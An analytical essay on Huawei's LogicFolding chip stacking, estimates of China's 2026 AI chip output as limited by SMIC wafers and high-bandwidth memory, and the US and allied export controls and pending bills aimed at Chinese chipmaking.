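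Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones. The standard Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 and the Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035. One commentator cited by IT之家 takes this as a sign that the yield of the finished stack is still low. That is possible, but phone makers often save their best chip for the expensive models anyway.

Heat is the other obvious problem, because two layers of circuits share one surface. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* that power density fell by 5.6%. This follows from Huawei's other figures, since 59% of the power in 62.5% of the area gives 94.4% of the old power density. The September paper *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He) argues that moving data uses more energy than computing with it, so shorter wires keep a folded chip cool.

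However, the 5.6% reduction applies only when the new core runs no faster than the old one. If Huawei uses the savings to raise the clock speed, heat output rises again. Geekerwan's results suggest the problem is manageable in a phone.

### Rivals with better processes can stack too

Caixin Global (2026) reports that Nvidia and TSMC said the industry had used stacking for a decade, and that heat and yield problems had doomed Intel's stacked Lakefield processor. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, also found little new in tau scaling. Splitting cores from their closest caches with bonds this dense still takes considerable skill, even though the general principle is old.

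Huawei expects LogicFolding to give it chips equivalent to a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce its own 1.4 nm chips in 2028 (Fortune, 2026). The two aren't physically equivalent, because Huawei's target again combines the transistors in several layers. Ahmad and Wagner put that target at 295 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Using the same method, they get 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip that stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one.

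Qualcomm may also be able to use Huawei's version of the method. In October 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to license each other's patents, and Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reports that the agreement includes patents on LogicFolding. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026) reports that Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents and that the transaction still needed regulatory approval.

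The deal suggests that Huawei's patents have some value, but it doesn't show that Qualcomm plans to build a folded phone chip, since companies also sign broad patent licences to avoid lawsuits. If Qualcomm did fold a chip made on TSMC's 2 nm process, Huawei would lose much of what it had gained. For now, Qualcomm has less reason to pay for a second die, because it can get more transistors from a better process.

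### More chips and more power for AI

A phone has room for one main processor, but a data centre can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Huawei joins two large dies in each Ascend 910C package, though Nvidia's recent AI chips do the same. Huawei then connects hundreds or thousands of these packages into one system.

Huawei's 2025 CloudMatrix 384 uses more power than the Nvidia system it competed with. The figures below give both systems' peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic and SemiAnalysis's estimates of their power use.

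| System | AI chips | Computing dies | Peak petaflops | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 768 | about 300 | about 560 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 144 | about 180 | about 145 |

Huawei's system was rated about 1.7 times as fast, but it needed more than five times as many dies and almost four times as much power. It used about 2.3 times as much electricity for each calculation. TSMC made many of the Ascend dies of that period, so the system isn't a clean example of design making up for weaker Chinese fabrication.

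Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, relies even more on the number of chips. Announced in September 2025 for late 2026, it would have 8,192 Ascend chips. By Huawei's comparison, that is about 57 times as many AI chips as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system, for 6.7 times the computing power. Each Ascend would therefore have about an eighth of the computing power of one Nvidia die, compared with about 60% in the 2025 systems. The two comparisons use different number formats, but they suggest that Huawei has to add chips faster to keep up with Nvidia.

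Adding chips works only if they can exchange data quickly. Huawei's Unified Bus, a single protocol for links throughout the system, reportedly cuts the delay in reading another chip's memory from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds, a claimed 500-fold improvement. But the baseline is ordinary network software, and Nvidia already uses much faster direct links between its chips, so the figure doesn't show how Huawei compares with Nvidia.

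The links between chips also have to fit around the edge of each die. Doubling a square die's width makes room for four times as many computing circuits but only twice as many edge connections. He's proposed solution is to move memory, power and optical links onto the faces of the die, where the space for them grows as fast as the space for computing. Huawei's optical module carries 8 terabits per second and can link equipment 100 metres apart, which makes very large systems easier to build.

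None of this removes the extra demand for electricity. He admits that tau is "a time law, not a joule law", and that a system ten times as fast could satisfy it while using ten times as much power.

LogicFolding itself will take longer to reach AI chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* says Huawei expects to use it in the Ascend 990 around 2030. Heat and defects will be harder to manage in a large AI chip than in the Kirin 9050 Pro.

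## What limits China's output of AI chips

Huawei makes up for slower AI chips by linking more of them together, so its computing power depends on how many chips it can get as well as how fast each one is. Each chip requires working dies from a foundry, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a packaging line to join the two. A shortage of any one of these limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

### From wafers to finished chips

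The number of working dies is a simple product:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

The scarcest input then sets the number of finished chips:

finished chips = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

A shortage of memory can prevent better yields from increasing chip output. For example, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 90 hypothetical dies of 600 mm², of which 18 work at a 20% yield and 72 at an 80% yield. If each chip needs two dies and eight stacks of memory, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, one wafer supplies enough dies for 9 chips at the lower yield and 36 at the higher. But 36 chips need 288 stacks. If the manufacturer can get only 72 stacks for each wafer, it finishes 9 chips at either yield, and at the higher yield the 54 spare dies go into storage.

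If memory is plentiful and only 20% of a wafer's 90 dies are good, a design that does 50% more work per die is equivalent to having 27 good dies instead of 18. Designing chips to tolerate defects could help even more, especially when yield is low. If spare cores make half of the 72 faulty dies usable, the wafer gives 54 usable dies, three times as many as before. At an 80% yield, the same spare cores would save only 9 dies, increasing output by an eighth.

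Access to a leading foundry would help more. Raising the yield from 20% to 80% would quadruple the number of good dies, and each die could also hold more transistors. The research institute Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P process at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice that of SMIC's N+3. Together, these changes would give roughly eight times as many working transistors per wafer.

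Huawei would probably gain less from better chip design than from a better foundry. Nvidia's B300 has a peak rating of 13.5 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, against 2 for Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 has about twice the die area, so its performance per unit of area is a little over three times as high. Some of that advantage surely comes from TSMC's process, but even if it all came from design, matching it would help Huawei less than a better foundry would.

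If memory is scarce, a higher yield no longer adds any chips, although it lets the designer use larger dies. Getting more work from each chip still helps, and so does a design that needs less memory.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A yield figure means little without the size of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chips work, but the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The table extends the example to other sizes, assuming that defects occur at random and that any defect ruins a die.

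| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Working silicon per wafer (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 | 44,000 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 20,000 |
| Hypothetical die | 600 | 90 | 21% | 19 | 11,400 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 | 9,400 |
| Very large AI die | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 | 6,500 |

The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, because TSMC made many of the older ones and SMIC makes the new ones. If the 70% figure is about right, Huawei gets twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller dies.

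This made the Ascend 950 slower than the older 910C. Epoch AI measures chips in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the rated computing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. On that scale, the 950 rates about 0.5 and the 910C about 0.8.

### Where the figures for SMIC's yield and cost come from

In *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. It cites *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*, an article on the hardware site TechPowerUp. That article repeats a social media post summarising a report by the South Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities. The post gives the same cost figure, but puts the yield at "roughly one-third", not 20%.

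A Korean newspaper article reposted on SemiWiki quotes Kiwoom's analyst as expecting SMIC's yield to be less than a third of TSMC's, which the article puts at over 90%, and its price to be about 50% higher. These were forecasts for a process that SMIC had not yet put into mass production. Evertiq attributes very similar numbers to the Financial Times, but the low yield there is for SMIC's 7 nm process. Kiwoom may have worked out its figures independently or reused older ones.

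The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If a third as many chips work, each working chip costs three times as much, even if the wafers cost the same. A price only 50% higher would mean that SMIC or the Chinese government was absorbing much of the cost. If the extra 40 to 50% applies to the wafer instead, each working chip would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's.

None of these sources gives the die size for its yield figure. According to the table above, the same factory could yield 70% on phone chips and 20% on large AI chips in the same month. It is also unclear which process the forecast describes, since teardowns put SMIC's newest process in the 7 nm class.

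I would therefore treat 20% as a plausible yield for a large AI die, but not as a measurement.

### Three estimates for 2026

Starting from factory capacity, Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They thought 20,000 a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That must be a slip for millions per year, because 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million 910C dies even if every one worked.

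According to one forecast, memory would run out long before wafers did. The Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. With unlimited memory, Huawei could make over 5 million by the same forecast.

The 5 million figure probably overstates what China could produce with more memory alone. Reaching it would take more than 10 million working dies. Even if SMIC used all 60,000 wafers a month for them, about one die in six would have to work, which is close to the 18% in the table. At that yield, SMIC would have no wafers left for phone chips.

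Epoch AI instead added up the memory Huawei could get from each source and estimated 1.5 million chips for 2026. The last column splits Epoch's total of 880,000 H100 equivalents according to its rating of each chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
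| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100 equivalents, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of that.

The two estimates differ by a factor of five or more, but they roughly agree on Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate 2 million stacks, or about 32 million gigabytes, for the whole country. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips use about 23 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that other designers get a quarter of CXMT's output. Nearly all the difference comes from the other rows, which Patel and colleagues left out of their 2026 forecast.

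Huawei uses slower memory in its 950PR chip, although such memory had been thought unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR handles prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but strains memory less than writing the answer does. Huawei can then save its high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which has two and a half times the 950PR's memory bandwidth. By Epoch AI's figures, this design choice accounts for over 40% of Huawei's computing output in 2026.

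The American Enterprise Institute estimates that in 2024 Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV lithography machines, which can make 7 nm-class chips with multi-patterning. Each machine could expose up to 2.4 million wafers a year. The institute concludes that these machines alone could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafers, and that China could almost certainly print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wanted for 2026.

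A machine would reach the ceiling of 2.4 million only by running at 275 wafers an hour for every hour of the year. A 7 nm-class chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them need two to four exposures each. If the 90 machines did all of this work at that rate, they could process about 2 million wafers a year, or more than 160,000 a month, which is over three times Patel and colleagues' figure for SMIC at the end of 2025. Using cheaper machines for the coarser layers would raise this number, but factories also use immersion machines for older kinds of chips, and every machine has some downtime, both of which lower it.

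The more modest claim about 1.6 million dies is much more likely to be right. At 18 good dies per wafer, making that many in a year would take about 7,400 wafers a month. But the calculation leaves out memory, so it doesn't show how many AI chips China could finish.

### How much the guesses matter

All three estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about yields, wafer numbers and smuggling, and small changes in the assumptions can have large effects. For example, Epoch AI treats the forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as figures for the end of each year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these two assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

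Epoch AI's figures for smuggling are even less certain. It took the unusual rise in revenue at two distributors suspected of smuggling and converted it into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative".

The estimates aren't independent either. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, which also published Patel and colleagues' forecast. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, but the match is weaker support than it looks because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

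### Memory binds Huawei, and wafers may bind its rivals

By these estimates, Huawei should have enough logic wafers. At 50 good dies per wafer, 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 3,600 wafers a month. Forty million phone chips a year would take another 10,000 or so. The total is less than a third of the capacity Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025.

Other reports, though, describe a shortage of wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint than design. Reports that the Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output and favouring Huawei also suggest a shortage.

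One explanation is that SMIC has fewer usable wafers, or lower yields, than Patel and colleagues assumed. Another is that Huawei gets most of what it needs while the other designers wait. Memory could then limit Huawei's output, while wafer supply limits a start-up that has a finished design but no production slot. Both explanations are probably partly right.

Recent price rises support the view that memory limits output. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says Huawei raised the price of its 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%. The report attributes the increases to the soaring cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Any shortage would push prices up, so the increases alone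 don't show that memory is the cause.

Higher prices make Huawei's chips look like worse value. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which gave Nvidia's B300 about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. If the 950DT is priced at $37,000, the B300 provides more than six times as much.

Patel and colleagues also point out that during trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for access to TSMC or to lithography machines. This may suggest that HBM is what China needs most, but a government may instead ask for what it thinks it can get.

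*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei had admitted that supply couldn't keep up. Two months later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. If so, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026.

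The American Enterprise Institute disagrees, calling logic fabrication the most consequential bottleneck, ahead of memory and packaging, and the hardest to replicate. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) names lithography equipment and memory production as hard bottlenecks. It puts China's logic fabrication three to five years behind TSMC, and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory companies. These views are compatible with a memory shortage today, because the bottleneck that takes longest to fix need not be the first to limit production.

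There is less evidence on packaging. Epoch AI assumes that memory will limit output through 2028, and says its estimates for those years are upper bounds if packaging or logic runs short first.

### Is software the real limit?

Software affects how much work each chip does, though not how many chips a factory makes. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced almost five times as much output per chip with one program for running models as with another. A gain that large would help Huawei more than doubling its chip production.

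Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CEIAS finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training.

Huawei has been raising the prices of its AI chips and still can't meet demand, which suggests that poor software isn't the main limit on sales. Software probably limits the useful work China gets from its chips more than it limits the number of chips China makes.

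### A memory shortage is still a fabrication problem

CXMT's factories are separate from SMIC's, but HBM is hard to make for similar reasons. The manufacturer makes ordinary memory dies, cuts vertical connections through them, and stacks eight or more. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers had a 95% chance of being good, only about 66% of the stacks would work.

China has enough memory wafers in general, but it mostly lacks the ability to turn them into working HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026, just under 15% of the world's total for DRAM. But in the forecast Epoch AI uses, only 30,000 a month would go to HBM by the end of the year. CXMT lacked the equipment to convert more of its lines and still had to improve its yields.

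The scarcest input for Huawei's AI chips in 2026 probably comes from a factory, but improving SMIC's process wouldn't supply it, which complicates the usual account of China's lag.

### SMIC's processes spread to other factories

SMIC may not remain the only foundry in China with a 7 nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong group, because the government told it to. Chen (2026) reports in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* that another Hua Hong company completed its purchase of 97.5% of HLMC in September 2026.

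A licence gives HLMC the manufacturing process, but the company still needs suitable machines and time to raise its own yields. Neither source gives the number of wafers HLMC will produce.

Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei owns and runs a network of new factories. They cite reports that these could produce more than SMIC by 2026, and estimate that Huawei has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools, partly to copy them. But they say SMIC still did all of Huawei's high-volume production in China in September 2025, so the new factories were at an early stage.

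As long as memory is scarce, more logic wafers would do little to increase Huawei's output of AI chips. They would help Cambricon and other designers that can't get enough wafers from SMIC, if those companies could find memory. The additional wafers could also make restrictions aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

Logic chips could become Huawei's main problem again within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. The product of the two ratios, which is the total gap, would fall from nearly 200 times to about 100 times, but logic chips would account for a much larger share of it.

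Huawei could respond by pairing more computing power with each gigabyte of memory. That would take more logic silicon per chip, and Huawei could then run out of SMIC's wafers before it runs out of CXMT's memory. HLMC's extra capacity would then matter far more to Huawei than it does now.

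## Which step of chip making each export control restricts

The United States and its allies restrict many of the inputs that Chinese chip companies might run short of, but under separate rules that apply under different conditions. The table lists the main inputs, roughly in the order they are used in making a chip.

| Step | Main controls | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | US, August 2022 | Software for chips with gate-all-around transistors | In force; the US withdrew its wider 2025 limits |
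| EUV lithography | Netherlands, 2019 | Any sale to China | In force |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands and Japan, 2023; wider Dutch rules, September 2024 | The machine's technical performance | In force; a US bill would tighten them |
| Other chipmaking tools | US, October 2022 and December 2024 | The type of tool, or the chips the plant makes | In force; the same bill would tighten them |
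| Foundry service | US, 2020, October 2022 and January 2025 | The customer, or the chip's speed or transistor count | In force |
| High-bandwidth memory | US, December 2024 | Bandwidth per unit of area | In force |
| Finished AI chips | US, October 2022 and October 2023, partly relaxed in January 2026 | Computing performance | In force; a US bill would tighten them |

### Software for a new kind of transistor

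In SMIC's advanced transistors and those of TSMC's 3 nm processes, the gate covers three sides of a thin fin. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely and controls the current better at very small sizes. In August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided to require a licence for software "specially designed" to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors. This took effect that October, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The requirement covers programs specially designed to turn a chip's code into a finished layout, or to optimise power or timing.

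Other governments had already agreed to this control in December 2021 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. The United States had no such agreement for the broader chip rules it issued in October 2022.

The software rule may be narrower than it looks. BIS admitted that it can be hard to tell which programs are "specially designed" for the new transistors. Export Compliance Daily's *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (2022) reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens asked how the term applied to software also used for other chips. Synopsys wanted BIS to confirm that exceptions in the definition could exempt such software. The companies stood to benefit from a narrow reading, but their question was fair because a design program can support several kinds of transistor.

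The rule on software for designing gate-all-around chips has so far had little effect on China's best-known chips, because Xiaomi's XRING O3 and Huawei's Kirin chips all use fin transistors (FinFETs). It would matter if Xiaomi followed its rivals to TSMC's 2 nm process, which uses gate-all-around transistors, or if SMIC developed its own. Restricting software is probably most effective before anyone in China has a copy.

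### Tools and the plants that use them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a much broader rule on 7 October 2022. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, chipmaking tools, and goods for supercomputers and chip factories. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the rule's aim as restricting China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips". The US government has therefore never relied on fabrication controls alone.

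BIS restricted some tools by type. It requires licences for many other American goods if they will be used in plants that make advanced memory or logic chips with fin or gate-all-around transistors at 14 or 16 nm or finer. BIS normally refuses licences for these plants if they are Chinese-owned and judges foreign-owned ones case by case. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* also lists limits on what American citizens and residents may do for Chinese chipmakers.

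Export controls that depend on which chips a plant makes are hard to enforce, because an etching machine bought for 28 nm chips can also help make 7 nm ones. US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check where a machine ended up, which can take months, and Chinese security staff escort them on the visit. The House Select Committee on the CCP gives the example of HLMC, the foundry that is licensing SMIC's processes. Reuters reported that HLMC was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai, but the plant wasn't on the Entity List when the committee wrote its 2026 report. HLMC may already have the tools it needs by the time governments agree to restrict it.

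EUV lithography is simpler to police because the Dutch ban applies to all of China. The committee considers the ban the main success of the controls, and China still can't make 5 nm chips at scale.

The allies were much slower to restrict immersion DUV machines. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement in January 2023, and all three then published controls. But the Dutch government didn't extend its rules to more immersion machines and to inspection tools until September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute says the delay gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, which is hard to explain without stockpiling.

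A factory can use these machines for many years, so a ban on new sales limits how much capacity Chinese companies can add but doesn't reduce the capacity they already have.

A ban on servicing could act faster. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. But the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese factories were upgrading older ASML machines using second-hand parts and engineers from other companies. Under a ban, the machines would probably become less accurate and break down more often rather than all stop at once.

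SMIC has been testing a Chinese-made 28 nm-class immersion machine for 7 nm chips. The institute also cites this machine as an example of what current export rules miss, but no export rule could have stopped SMIC from getting a machine made in China. It is better evidence that foreign suppliers may eventually lose control over the supply of this kind of tool.

### Foundry orders and finished chips

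Foundry controls can take effect within days, but designers can respond by stockpiling dies, switching to SMIC or ordering through another company, as happened with Sophgo's orders from TSMC. The January 2025 rule was meant to stop such indirect orders. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called for the rule to be enforced, which suggests that the government hasn't been applying it strictly.

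A ban on finished chips stops legal sales immediately. The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the data rate of their links to other chips, so Biren and Nvidia could both avoid the limits by slowing the links. BIS dropped the data-rate condition in October 2023.

Chinese companies can keep using the chips they have already bought, so the ban hurts them more with each new generation they miss. The ban leaves Chinese design skill intact and gives Chinese designers more customers. According to CSIS, TrendForce expects Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

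The United States relaxed the chip controls in January 2026, when BIS dropped its presumption against licences for Nvidia's H200. Sellers had to accept limits on volume, screen their customers and have the chips tested independently in the United States. They also had to certify that the sales wouldn't take supply or foundry capacity from American buyers.

The H200 has about the same computing power as Nvidia's older H100 but more memory. If all 400,000 H200s reportedly on their way to leading Chinese companies had arrived, they would have provided about 45% as much computing power as Epoch AI expected from Huawei's entire 2026 output. No change to the export controls on chipmaking tools could have had as large an effect in one year.

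China probably received fewer chips than that. CSIS reports that the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and planning to cap imports. By December, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China in one quarter from less advanced chips.

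Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips abroad. ByteDance reportedly has access to about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. Each B200 is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so together they would provide nearly a tenth as much computing power as Huawei's estimated 2026 output. The House Select Committee on the CCP says current rules don't restrict this kind of access.

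Smuggling brings an unknown number of additional chips into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were reaching the country this way, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would tighten controls at different steps. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said they might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to be included. The bills weren't yet law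 on 4 December.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access to chips in foreign data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
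- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, including those from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allies would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing. ASML would need an American licence to service restricted machines in China, but wouldn't face an outright ban. Limits on servicing could act faster than any other part of a tool control, so the effect now depends largely on how many licences the government grants.

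Support for the three bills doesn't follow party lines. The White House opposed them in August 2026, according to Semafor, but the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House leaders to keep them in the defence bill.

### Does Chinese design skill mean that controls must guard fabrication?

The usual case for controlling fabrication has two premises and a conclusion:

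1. Chinese designers are capable.
2. Capable designers can turn any access to a foundry into advanced chips.
3. Export controls must therefore guard fabrication.

A few Chinese companies are capable chip designers, though this is clearer for phone chips than for AI chips. Most of China's 4,300 design companies may be unable to lay out an advanced chip, but that matters little for export controls. China needs only a few good designers if the government can direct scarce wafers to them, as it reportedly does for Huawei.

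China could probably catch up in chips if it had access to a leading foundry, together with memory, software and about three years of design work. Foundry access alone is not enough. The best evidence for its importance is Sophgo's orders from TSMC, because Huawei built hundreds of thousands of AI chips from the dies TSMC made. But those chips also needed foreign high-bandwidth memory. The quality of the foundry matters too. Huawei has access to SMIC but still doesn't have a processor core as fast as Apple's from 2020, and Mikron could do almost nothing for Russia's designers.

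Even with that correction, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If Chinese designers are good, leaving foundries open to them would defeat the controls, but closing the foundries might not be enough, because a Chinese company using an Nvidia chip in Malaysia doesn't need a Chinese designer or a Chinese factory.

Export controls on fabrication can target several things, including memory and the tools used to make logic chips. If memory supply limits Huawei's output in 2026, restricting SMIC's supply of lithography machines would do little to reduce that output this year. It could have a much larger effect in 2028, when logic wafers may be scarce again. Tool controls take years to affect output, so a government would need to impose them before that shortage appears.

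A better argument for restricting fabrication is that only a few companies make the tools that are hardest to build. ASML sells all of the world's EUV machines and, by the American Enterprise Institute's figures, about 90% of immersion DUV machines. Governments can also inspect shipments of these machines, which weigh many tonnes, but can't take back what an engineer knows. There would be reason to control tools even if Chinese designers were mediocre, because Huawei can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together, provided it can get the wafers.

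### Who wants tighter tool controls

The American Enterprise Institute wants governments to judge a lithography machine by what it can do instead of what the buyer says it's for. Regulators would set limits on measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and overlay accuracy (how precisely the machine aligns one pattern with another). Overlay is a sensible choice because multi-patterning depends on it. The institute also wants the United States to refuse exports of advanced lithography machines to anywhere in China by default, and to work with allies to end servicing of capable machines already there.

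If the allies refuse, the institute would extend the foreign direct product rule to ASML's machines as a last resort. The United States has strong leverage over these machines because Cymer, in California, makes their light sources. The House Select Committee on the CCP supports much the same measures through the MATCH Act.

The committee and the institute's best evidence is the contrast between EUV machines, which a countrywide ban kept out of China, and DUV machines, which Chinese companies bought in bulk. Their figures for the threat look less consistent. The committee cites an official American estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while the institute cites reported shipments of 800,000. The two figures could both be right if stockpiled TSMC dies made up most of the difference. If so, Chinese factories were making few AI chips in 2025, and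 the argument for urgency depends on a forecast of how fast they will expand.

ASML has the most to lose from the MATCH Act, which could put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). ASML has a commercial interest in making this claim, but SMIC's tests of a Chinese immersion machine give it some support.

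European governments object mainly to American control over European exports. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports the Dutch position in November. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, later called the US export control bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers. Germany has its own stake because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

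The allies are divided. People's Daily Online and Xinhua are Chinese state outlets with an interest in showing that division, but The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) also reports the EU's support for the Dutch. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

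Dutch engineers do the servicing and the Dutch government licenses the sales, so an American law that alienates that government could make the existing controls harder to run, including the EUV ban that both sides of the dispute agree on.

### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

CSIS argues that the main effect of the controls since 2022 has been to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips and tools. The government had promoted these for years, with an estimated $150 billion of public money since 2014, but customers preferred better foreign products until they faced the threat of losing their foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and they now supply 40% of the market for etching and thin-film tools. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China would be growing much faster if Chinese factories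 weren't replacing their products.

This is a plausible explanation for the timing, because subsidies alone had achieved little before 2022. But the figures don't show how much of the increase would have happened anyway. Beijing set its goals for self-sufficiency in 2015, and Chinese tools have also improved since then. CSIS mentions that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls came in, but the October rule was in force for less than three months of that year, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

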